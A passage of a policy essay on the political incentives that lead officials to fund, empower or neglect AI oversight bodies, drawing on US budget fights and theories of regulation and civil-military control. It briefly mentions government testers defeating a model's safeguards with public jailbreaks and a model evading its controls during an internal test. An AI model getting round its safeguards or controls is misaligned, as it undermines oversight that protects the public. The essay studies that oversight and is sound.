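# Political incentives of elected officials and ministries to fund and empower oversight of AI developers

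## What AI oversight bodies do and what it takes to fund and empower them

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; several laws call them frontier developers. Since 2023 a number of governments have set up public oversight bodies to test, audit, investigate or regulate these companies. The Biden administration founded the American one in the Commerce Department in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Most such bodies have small budgets, and few can compel a developer to do anything.

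Voters seem to want more than this. About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A vast majority also favour making the companies meet independent safety benchmarks (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Yet CAISSI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

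Low salience may explain the gap, because people can hold a view firmly and still give it little weight when they vote. Officials may also share the public's view but find that every step towards a stronger body takes resources they would rather use elsewhere. Telling which explanation applies requires looking at what officials do at each step, so this section describes the steps first.

### From voluntary testing to an order to stop

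Officials can give an oversight body capacity, powers, or both. Capacity is the staff, money, equipment and access it needs to do its work. Powers are its legal authority to demand information, require testing or delays, impose fines, and order a model's withdrawal.

Voluntary testing needs the least legal authority. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (Brookings, 2025) describes the first results. In November 2024 the institute's staff published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which measured its biological and cyber capabilities and its skill at software and AI development. The staff also defeated the model's safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks, which are ways of framing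 a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. A report on OpenAI's o1 model followed a month later.

Voluntary testing of AI models requires people who can design the tests, computing power, and a company that agrees to hand over its model. It needs no new statute, so a government can start it within months, but the company or a later government can end it just as quickly. The findings are also not binding. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that neither developers nor other federal offices have any legal duty to listen to the US centre, CAISI. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has far more staff and money and seems to get more done. In their published accounts of recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans.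 The comparison is rough because the companies choose what to include in those documents, but it is some reason to think that staff and money are worth having even without regulatory powers.

A statute that makes incident reporting compulsory has to define an incident, set a deadline, name the office that receives reports and set a penalty for failing to report. A small staff can run such a scheme because developers do most of the work, but it will learn only of events that developers noticed and chose to class as incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill of this kind in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit duties where a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

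For an audit to be compulsory, the law has to give the auditor a right of access to a company's models, records and staff, even if the company objects. The oversight body also needs either its own inspectors or private ones whom it licenses and whose licenses it can revoke. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chose private auditors in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. As Transformer describes it, a developer would have had to retain a licensed auditor but could have ignored every recommendation the auditor made.

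Stopping a model is the most demanding task an oversight body could have. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A body with that authority would need a legal standard for using it, evidence that would hold up in court, lawyers to defend its decisions, and a head willing to confront a very rich company. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable without a statute granting such authority. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and Transformer reports that CAISSI's tests of the models had little influence on it. A government can therefore have the power to stop a model without giving any of that power to its oversight body. Testing and regulation are more closely linked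 for cars. ABC News notes that federal researchers crash vehicles, publish the data and prescribe national safety standards.

### The officials who decide

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but a committee chair decides whether the committee takes it up and has considerable influence over amendments. In June 2026 Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, dropped an amendment on the effects of data centres because, she said, the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it. Appropriators, the members who write the yearly spending bills, control the money. The president and the Commerce Secretary choose who runs the centre and what its staff work on.

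In parliamentary systems fewer people hold these controls. Ministers bring most of the bills that pass, the finance ministry divides the money among departments, and the head of government settles disputes between departments and largely controls the timetable. A minister backed by the prime minister and the treasury can move fast. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, as Transformer reports in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Pay matters a great deal in this field. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that experts who can test models easily earn more in private companies, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

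All of these officials draw on political capital, the limited stock of favours, agenda time, party goodwill and public standing that they use up when they push a contested measure. Opposition can come from other politicians as well as from industry. Lau and colleagues note that after the midterm elections of November 2026, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI because it would have cut into their own jurisdictions, an objection they could hold without opposing AI oversight.

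### One bill and the places where it can die

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put CAISSI into permanent law. It is a useful case because it has little open opposition. The Trump administration and members of both parties have spoken in favour of a statute.

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, explained its purpose at a hearing in January 2026, saying it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk reported in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He first put the centre into the Great American AI Act, which ran to nearly 270 pages and included a preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state laws. Most Democrats found the clause too broad and the draft stalled, so Obernolte and Trahan tried to pass its parts separately. A lack of technical staff also makes drafting harder. Samuel Hammond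 of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction.

Obernolte and four co-sponsors introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026. The Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, with funding of $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He did the same with an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Publicly, he said that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks,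 reports that House rules kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both reasons may be true, but only the ceiling explains the exact figure.

After committee, a bill needs floor time in both chambers, and party leaders ration that time. A Senate bill to put the centre into law cleared its committee by voice vote in 2024, then lapsed without being voted down. Four senators reintroduced it in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of a Congress must start again, and the present Congress ends in January 2027.

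If H.R. 9363 became law, the centre would still have no new money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the two steps Congress follows. An authorisation creates a body or permits spending on it, and an appropriation lets the body draw on the Treasury through a separate, usually yearly, law. The Congressional Budget Office describes an authorised sum as guidance for later decisions, and Congress departs from that guidance freely. For 2022 it appropriated $461 billion linked to authorisations that had already expired, and it has funded CAISSI without a dedicated statute.

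A body can keep its legal mandate and still close for lack of money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members technical advice and produced some 750 reports over 23 years. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and the office closed, although its founding statute was never repealed. The office cost $22 million a year, a trivial sum in a federal budget, but funding such a body apparently takes significant political capital. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that Congress could fund such bodies at any level it liked, but few politicians will argue for it because voters tend to assume that Congress is already overstaffed.

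Saturno explains that under House rules, an appropriation above an authorised limit counts as unauthorised, so members can object to it on the floor. A sponsor who accepts a $20 million limit to keep a bill moving may therefore make it harder to appropriate $100 million later, although Congress can override its own rules.

The wording of an appropriation matters as well as the amount. The fiscal 2026 text quoted by Federal Budget IQ sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency. For the centre it provides "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but guarantees no minimum. The institute's own budget is in dispute. In May 2026 House appropriators voted 32 to 28 for a 2027 bill that would cut a group of science agencies, including the institute, by 31 per cent, as Mondaq reported in *A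 Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). By contrast, the full House passed the bill for veterans and military construction by 400 to 15 the same month. Mondaq expects the final science figures to land closer to the middle. They will come late, because the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. During such gaps Congress usually funds agencies at about the previous year's rate, so a growing body gets little or no increase.

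Once an oversight body has money, it also has to hire and keep staff. The White House removed CAISSI's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers fear that the move will let politics distort the centre's findings, while others told the Associated Press that it could bring prominence and perhaps money. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself determine who runs it or whether anyone acts on its tests. The administration did not need a vote in Congress when it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

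### Telling willingness from attention

Hearings, statements and inquiries give AI oversight attention. They take an official an afternoon and some staff time, and may bring press coverage. Lasting capacity consists of staff, money and legal powers that remain after the coverage ends. Much of what Congress enacts on AI provides only attention. In the spending package of February 2026, Congress told the communications regulator to brief it on AI-generated robocalls within 60 days, and gave the Treasury 270 days to report on its use of AI in sanctions and money-laundering work (Mondaq, *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*, 2026). Such orders can be useful, since a legislator may learn from a report that an agency is short of staff, but they don't provide the staff.

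Speeches and newly introduced bills are weak evidence that officials are willing to spend political capital on AI oversight. Officials give speeches supporting oversight whether or not they intend to do so. A legislator can introduce a bill without anyone else's agreement, which helps explain how legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026. A unanimous committee vote is somewhat better evidence, but the members who voted for H.R. 9363 had postponed the disagreement over funding.

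Stronger evidence comes from acts that require sacrifice or risk. Appropriators who provide money leave less for other uses, and legislators who enact a power confront those who will be subject to it. Using a power carries the most risk, because the official who blocks a model will have to answer for the consequences. However, a regulator may leave a power unused either because it is timid or because companies comply knowing the power exists. A refusal is also ambiguous. Obernolte, for example, withdrew his $100 million amendment but kept arguing for the money.

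Theories of official incentives, research on civilian control of armed forces, and the histories of other regulated industries can show why officials neglect oversight and what has changed their minds, though in settings that differ from AI. Experiments and surveys can show what changes legislators' stated views, while polls and election returns can show what voters ask for and reward. Budgets and legislative records can show what officials were willing to fund and enact in the end.

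## Theories of when politicians support regulation

Most theories of regulation assume that politicians want above all to keep their jobs. This is a simplification, since many officials care about policy for its own sake, but it gives fairly specific predictions. The theories differ on what wins and loses elections. Some focus on what voters notice and whom they blame, and others on the organised groups that help pay for campaigns.

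### Credit and blame

In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew identified three activities that members of Congress use to get re-elected. Advertising spreads a member's name with little or no issue content. Credit claiming means acting so that people believe the member personally got the government to do something they like. Position taking means publicly stating a judgement, whether in a speech, a newsletter or a roll-call vote. The statement has to please voters, but the member doesn't have to bring about any result.

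Politicians most easily get credit for what Mayhew called particularised benefits. The government gives these to a specific person, group or district, apparently case by case, so that the local member seems to have had a hand in them. A dam is the classic example, and a member may get credit for one he had nothing to do with. Voters are more sceptical when a member claims credit for a large national measure, because they know that many members took part and cannot easily find out who did what. One House member told an interviewer that when he mentioned to constituents that he had sponsored an act, they heard only that it might help them, so he began to talk about supporting it instead.

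Unlike a dam's benefits, those of an AI oversight body are spread over the whole country and consist largely of prevented accidents. Mayhew's argument therefore implies that legislators will give many speeches and introduce many bills about AI, but make little effort to get testers hired and paid.

He allowed for two relevant exceptions. First, members can claim credit for specialised committee work if a small audience follows it closely and can offer something in return. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the House and Senate Post Office Committees and supplied money and volunteers to members who backed them on pay. AI safety groups, newspapers and the developers themselves could be that audience for a member who works on CAISSI's budget. Second, members who nearly lost their last election may take a risk on a new issue. Senator Warren Magnuson took up consumer affairs after a surprisingly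 narrow win in 1962. If AI oversight follows this pattern, its early champions in Congress should come disproportionately from insecure seats.

*Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, tests part of this argument. It finds that legislators who claim credit more often are more effective, and that survey respondents believe the claims and respond well to them, but that few claims reach the public. These results suggest that voters are less sceptical than Mayhew supposed and that the main obstacle is getting their attention. Voters who believe a member's claims may still not reward the member for preventing an accident, which is a question for studies of spending on prevention.

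In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians who fear blame typically keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave unpopular decisions to others, or support a position once it has become popular.

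Politicians could use each of these strategies on AI. A party leader under pressure from both worried voters and rich developers could avoid choosing between them by never scheduling a vote. After an accident, the same leader could support whichever bill is already advancing. A minister could hand the difficult decisions to an agency and then blame the agency. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, added that negative messaging had spread from election campaigns into policymaking, where it tends to produce stalemate.

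Blame avoidance alone isn't enough to predict whether an official will support an oversight body. The official can blame the body when something goes wrong, but may also be blamed for its failures for having created it. Either effect could be larger.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an official faces the voters in four years and judges every outcome by its effect, in percentage points, on the chance of re-election. If a visible AI failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one before the election is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent.

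If a failure happens and no oversight body exists, the official loses 10 points, so her expected loss is 1.85 points. Creating a body lowers the four-year risk by a fifth, to 14.8 per cent, and lowers the blame to 6 points because she can show that she acted. Her expected loss falls to 0.89 points, so the body is worth 0.96 points to her. She declines to create it because she would lose 1.2 points in favours, agenda time and donations getting it through, after subtracting any credit she earns.

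| Yearly chance of a failure | Chance over four years | Expected loss without a body | Expected loss with a body | Gain | Choice at a cost of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 1.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Decline |
| 10% | 34.4% | 3.44 | 1.65 | 1.79 | Support |

At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the politician supports the oversight body, even though the body itself is the same. In general, her gain from the body is P × (B − (1 − r) × B′), where P is the chance of a failure before the election, r is the share of that risk the body removes, and B and B′ are the blame she would face for a failure without and with the body. With these numbers, she starts to support the body at a yearly risk of about 6.3 per cent. A near miss could win her support by raising her estimate of the risk above that level.

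Now suppose that creating the body makes her responsible for its failures, so that the blame for each failure rises from 10 points to 12.5 instead of falling to 6. The body still prevents a fifth of failures, but 0.8 × 12.5 is 10, so she gains nothing at either level of risk and would have no reason to create the body even if it were free.

The same calculation shows that an official who cares only about re-election can prefer a body that looks active to one that prevents failures. At the 10 per cent risk, a body that prevents a fifth of failures but leaves blame at 10 points gains her only 0.69 points, so she declines to support it. A body that prevents no failures but lowers blame to 6 points gains her 1.38 points, so she supports it. If blame stayed at 10 points, a body would have to prevent about 35 per cent of failures to win her support. This is a reason to check whether a new body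 gets staff and access.

Support also depends on how far away the politician's next election is. A senator six years from an election would support the original body at a 5 per cent yearly risk (a gain of 1.38), while a House member two years from one would not support it even at 10 per cent (a gain of 0.99). Both results assume that voters punish an old failure as severely as a recent one, which is doubtful.

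A more serious problem is that the example assumes one official controls the outcome. If a backbencher's effort instead raises the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, his expected gain is only a tenth as large, or 0.18 points at the higher risk, but he still bears the full burden of his effort. The example therefore fits a minister or committee chair much better than most of the 535 members of Congress, each of whom would prefer that a colleague did the work.

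There is little evidence on whether creating an oversight body shields politicians from blame or makes them more answerable. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, showed survey respondents different versions of an executive's response to a crisis and found that taking responsibility may be politically advantageous. This is some reason to doubt the 12.5-point case. But the experiment varied only the response to a crisis, and the public might judge an official who had created an agency years earlier differently.

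### Who gains and who pays

The discussion so far has treated voters as a single group. The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked instead how a policy distributes its benefits and costs, most famously in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). People will organise when each of them stands to gain or lose a lot, but usually not when each stands to gain or lose only a little. This gives four kinds of politics, shown here with possible AI examples.

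| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: publishers against developers over training data | Client politics: licences that keep new developers out of the market |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory audits of developers | Majoritarian politics: a voluntary testing centre paid for from general taxes |

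An oversight body's place in Wilson's typology depends on its design. CAISSI, as H.R. 9363 describes it, is close to majoritarian, because each taxpayer would pay very little and developers would not have to do anything. The committee's unanimous vote is roughly what Wilson would have expected. If the centre could delay a model, or were funded by fees on the firms it regulates, the costs would shift to a handful of very rich companies.

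Wilson thought that such companies can lose when a policy entrepreneur, inside or outside government, mobilises the public by exposing a scandal or using a crisis, and puts the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. On this account, a law that grants strong powers needs both a shock and somebody ready to use it.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry can get four things from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes or in favour of complements, and price-fixing. It often prefers entry control to cash because newcomers would share a cash subsidy. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

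Stigler explains why a democracy would supply regulation that costs the public more than the industry gains. Voters decide on everything at once, at long intervals, and studying policies that each affect them only slightly isn't worth the effort. The political system therefore acts on the strong preferences of majorities and many strong preferences of minorities, but disregards weaker ones. A politician who denies favours to ten industries makes enemies of all ten, and can't win office on the votes of everybody who mildly dislikes those favours. In return for regulation, the industry gives its political party votes and resources.

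Stigler's theory is about salience as much as lobbying. It implies that officials would disregard even a large majority that wants tighter control of AI if the preference is weak, but that a strong preference should prevail.

Stigler's evidence for his famous claim is mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened railways less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Railways clearly influenced the limits, but so did farmers and, apparently, the public's interest in undamaged roads. Stigler also examined when states began to license eleven occupations, but he conceded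 that these results were not robust, with over half of the coefficients statistically insignificant.

Later readers have qualified Stigler's claim. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five core weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims.

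Sam Peltzman generalised Stigler's theory in 1976. In his model, an official sets a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π). Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with industry profit π, which itself depends on the price. The official chooses the price at which a slight increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the extra profit. At the profit-maximising price, a small cut barely reduces profit but still pleases consumers, so the official sets a lower price, and the industry earns a good profit but never the maximum.

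The same logic can be applied to officials choosing how strict AI oversight should be, rather than what price to set. The first steps, such as voluntary testing or a short incident report, cost developers little and please the public. Later steps cost developers more and more, while voters may hardly notice them. This suggests that officials will take the first steps but stop well short of creating a power to block models. If voters begin to care more, oversight is likely to become stricter, though not as strict as voters would like.

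### When developers want to be regulated

Developers can want regulation for at least three reasons. A costly licence can keep rivals out. Testing by a respected public body can reassure customers, such as banks and hospitals, that can't evaluate a model themselves. A federal law that preempts state laws can spare developers from complying with many different ones. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license developers of models above a certain level of capability. Critics saw the proposal as an attempt to keep competitors out.

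Stigler's theory gives that suspicion some support. He thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and he conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying because fewer firms can leave the work to others. His reasoning may apply to AI developers, which are few and rich. Rules meant to serve the public can also help big firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later observation that large, established firms can handle the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for new drugs far better than small innovators can. He made a similar point about the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit.

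However, Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. AI start-ups can similarly ask for exemptions. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a threshold is poor evidence that regulation is designed to hurt small rivals, although start-ups that grow past it will face the same duties.

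Capture that prevents regulation may be the more pressing worry. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned academic capture, meaning industry influence over the researchers whom officials consult. These are experts' perceptions, which can suggest where to look for influence but don't measure how much of it there is.

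A developer may therefore support a bill because it expects the bill to hurt its rivals more than itself, because it accepted a mild bill to avoid a harsher one, or because it agrees with the bill. The bill's text helps to distinguish these motives. Stigler's account is consistent with fixed costs that every entrant must pay, or with preemption combined with weak federal duties. It is a poor explanation for duties that grow with a company's size, or for enforcement by people the company can't choose.

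A regulator's capacity also affects its risk of capture. A regulator without its own testers has to rely on what developers tell it, and may come to see the problem as they do. Larger budgets don't prevent capture, but an agency that can run its own tests can at least use them to dispute a company's results.

### Agencies that their opponents help design

Stigler mostly asked why an industry gets regulation, while Terry Moe's 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* explains why the resulting agencies are often so badly designed. It argues that groups fight over an agency's structure because structure determines what the agency can do. To pass a bill, supporters of regulation usually have to compromise with opponents, who use the compromise to weaken the agency. Supporters also know they may lose the next election, so they bind the agency with detailed rules that a hostile successor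 can't easily change. These rules also make it harder for a friendly successor to run the agency well.

Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator founded in 1970. Labour unions, unsure who would hold power later, burdened it with provisions that forced it to act. Business won a fragmented structure through compromise, with the regulator in the Labor Department, one separate body doing the research and another hearing employers' appeals. Moe wrote that structure, in the case of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, "was a means of political attack and defense".

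Recent American proposals on AI have some of the features Moe describes, including the hiring cap in H.R. 9363 and the non-binding audits in the Great American AI Act. Supporters of a statute for the centre want to protect it from future administrations, which is the motive Moe attributes to an agency's supporters.

Almost any weakness can be interpreted as sabotage after the fact, even when it has a more ordinary cause. For example, the Appropriations Committee's ceiling may have kept the funding in H.R. 9363 low without any opponent of the centre asking for it. To tell whether Moe's theory or a simple shortage of money better explains the restrictions, it would help to know who requested each one and what they gave in return. A hiring cap that saves no money would be better evidence for the theory than a small budget, because a shortage of money would not explain it.

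### Fire alarms that nobody outside can ring

Once an agency exists, legislators must decide how closely to watch it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two methods. In police-patrol oversight, Congress regularly inspects a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Congress then acts on the complaints.

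McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from affected people and groups, to "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves. A patrol wastes time on conduct that nobody minds, and because it examines only a sample, it still misses some violations that harm a member's supporters. With alarms, the people affected do most of the work of finding problems, and the member gets credit for fixing them. Apparent neglect of oversight may therefore be an efficient division of labour. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) similarly describe committees and their chairs using oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, often in response to an alarm.

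*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute among scholars about principals (people who delegate a task) and agents (the better-informed people who carry it out). Some assume that expert agencies will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so delegating to them means giving up control. Others assume that legislators' oversight is enough to control the agencies. With AI there are two gaps in knowledge, because the developer knows more than the oversight body, which knows more than Congress.

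The alarm system depends on outsiders who can see the harm. Parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot can sue the company, call a reporter or write to their representative. But if a model evades its controls during an internal test, or a thief copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people outside the company may not find out, and there is not yet an injured constituent to complain. With the worst accidents, outsiders might not learn of the problem until the disaster happens.

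Incident-reporting laws require AI developers to report their own incidents or face a penalty, and whistleblower laws protect employees who report problems when the company doesn't. California's 2025 law does both. Such measures should appeal to legislators for the reasons McCubbins and Schwartz gave for "fire-alarm" oversight, since other people do most of the monitoring. They will probably pass more easily than laws that fund inspectors.

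Alarms such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections have limits. A duty to report incidents gives a developer some reason not to look very hard for them. An employee who reports a problem has to know what the law covers and risk their career in a small industry, even if the law forbids retaliation. Someone in government also has to understand the report. Occasional inspections would help with the first problem, because a developer that expects inspectors to find an unreported incident has more reason to report it. Alarms and patrols, such as inspections, therefore partly complement each other in AI oversight, whereas in the original argument legislators mostly choose between them.

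Legislators have similar difficulty monitoring the oversight body. Once CAISSI could no longer publish its assessments, outside researchers lost material they could have used to warn Congress that the testing was poor.

### Where the predictions conflict

Wilson and Stigler disagree about what happens when developers unite against a strong law. Wilson thought it could still pass if a scandal gave a political entrepreneur an opportunity. Stigler treated rules that truly burden an industry as exceptions, so he would expect the law to fail or to contain something that benefits the companies. A law that passed despite united opposition, contained no such benefit and kept its enforcement budget would be strong evidence for Wilson's view.

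Stigler and Moe both expect organised interests to shape an agency. Stigler expects firm licensing powers that established developers support, because an industry that wants to keep rivals out needs a regulator strong enough to turn them away. Moe instead expects vague authority, slow procedures and divided responsibilities, because opponents help to write the law. The weakness of most AI oversight bodies today seems to fit Moe's account better, though Stigler's could also explain it if established developers have not yet needed the state to protect them.

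Officials who want to avoid blame, as Weaver describes, should prefer a regulator with wide discretion and visible independence, since it can then take the blame for them. In Moe's account, supporters of regulation distrust future office-holders and want to write the decisions into the statute. An official avoiding blame would therefore prefer a bill that lets an agency choose when to block a model, while one who fears the next administration would prefer a bill that sets the threshold in law.

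Mayhew's argument and the illustrative calculation give different forecasts for the period after a serious AI incident. If officials benefit mainly from taking positions, they should hold hearings and introduce bills while the oversight body's budget stays about the same. If the incident convinces them that the yearly risk is nearer 10 per cent than 5, some who previously declined to fund oversight capacity should now do so. Both forecasts include hearings, so the way to distinguish them is to look at the oversight body's staff and budget two or three years later, provided that no second incident has restarted the process.

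## Civil-military relations: why elected officials neglect costly oversight

Elected governments depend on armed forces that know far more about war than ministers do and have the weapons to overthrow the government. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the basic puzzle as how to have a military strong enough to act yet subordinate enough to obey. The military's expertise makes this harder. Bland (1999), in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations*, pointed out that senior officers hold a monopoly on technical knowledge and also carry out the government's policies, which encourages them to interpret those policies for themselves.

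AI developers present a similar problem. A small group of experts builds something potentially dangerous, and the officials who are supposed to oversee them understand it less well. Research on armies can help explain why officials who could oversee such experts often neglect to. But most of the scholars who did this research never wrote about AI developers, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference that could fail where a company differs from an army.

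### Feaver's model of working and shirking

For decades, the leading theory of civilian control was Samuel Huntington's 1957 argument that professional officers will obey civilians who leave them to run military affairs. In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) replied that obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The Cold War gave Feaver some support, since American civilians habitually intruded into military affairs, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts, and the United States still prevailed.

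In Feaver's model, civilians are the principal and the military is their agent, and the civilians first decide how closely to monitor it. *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses the model for use in African democracies, lists the options. Civilians can limit what they delegate, offer the military more autonomy if it behaves, and screen the people who become officers. They can also rely on reporters, think tanks and rival branches of the armed forces as "fire alarms" that alert them to problems. More intrusively, they can send auditors and inspectors, or take back authority they had delegated. Intrusive monitoring takes more of the civilians' time, staff and goodwill, and they do less of it as those demands grow.

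The military then decides whether to "work" or "shirk". Working means diligently doing what the civilians want. Shirking includes laziness, but a general also shirks if he energetically pursues his own strategy against the government's wishes or exaggerates the cost of a mission he dislikes. The article compares the civilians to a car owner who has to take a mechanic's advice about repairs, knowing that the mechanic earns more from the expensive ones. Feaver didn't think that greater expertise entitles the military to overrule civilians, writing that "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong".

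If civilians discover shirking, they have to decide whether to punish it. They can monitor more closely, cut budgets, force officers out, prosecute them under military law, or rebuke them. Other principal-agent theories mostly assumed that principals would punish shirking, but Feaver didn't, partly because attempts to punish soldiers have often set off coups. Soldiers' willingness to die for their country also gives them moral standing, which makes it hard for politicians to confront them.

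In simplified notation, which is not Feaver's own, the military shirks when

G > d × q × F

where G is what it gains by having its own way, d is the chance that civilians detect the shirking, q is the chance that they punish it once they know, and F is how much the punishment hurts. Suppose that F is 50 points, and that light monitoring detects shirking 20 per cent of the time and intrusive monitoring 60 per cent. These numbers are invented.

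| Gain from shirking | Chance of punishment if caught | Expected penalty, light monitoring | Expected penalty, intrusive monitoring | What the military does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 15 | Obeys only under intrusive monitoring |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 9 | Shirks either way |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 15 | Obeys either way |

Intrusive monitoring changes behaviour only in the top row. Suppose an official loses 10 more points by using it than by using light monitoring. If shirking would do her 20 points of political damage, she will choose intrusive monitoring. If it would do her only 8 points of damage because voters aren't paying attention, she won't, even if the harm to the country is just as great.

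In the middle row, inspectors would detect more shirking but wouldn't prevent any, so an official who doubts anyone will be willing to punish shirking has little reason to hire them. In the bottom row, the military wants nearly the same thing as the civilians, so light monitoring is enough.

An official may therefore monitor lightly because voters are indifferent, because she can't punish the agent, or because she has good reason to trust it. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Friend and Weiner (2022) similarly distinguish a leader who defers to generals for political benefit from one whose generals dictate the choice, since civilian control requires civilians to make their own choices routinely.

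Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily resolve disputes between civilian leaders and officers. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that officers who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain more over the resources the president commits to a crisis.

Feaver restricted his theory to countries whose armed forces accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this restriction, arguing that a weak government can get help from abroad to punish its armed forces. For example, Southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup, and the African Union revoked Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005. But the coup leaders in Mauritania stayed in power, which shows the limits of such help.

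### Why Latin American politicians neglected defence

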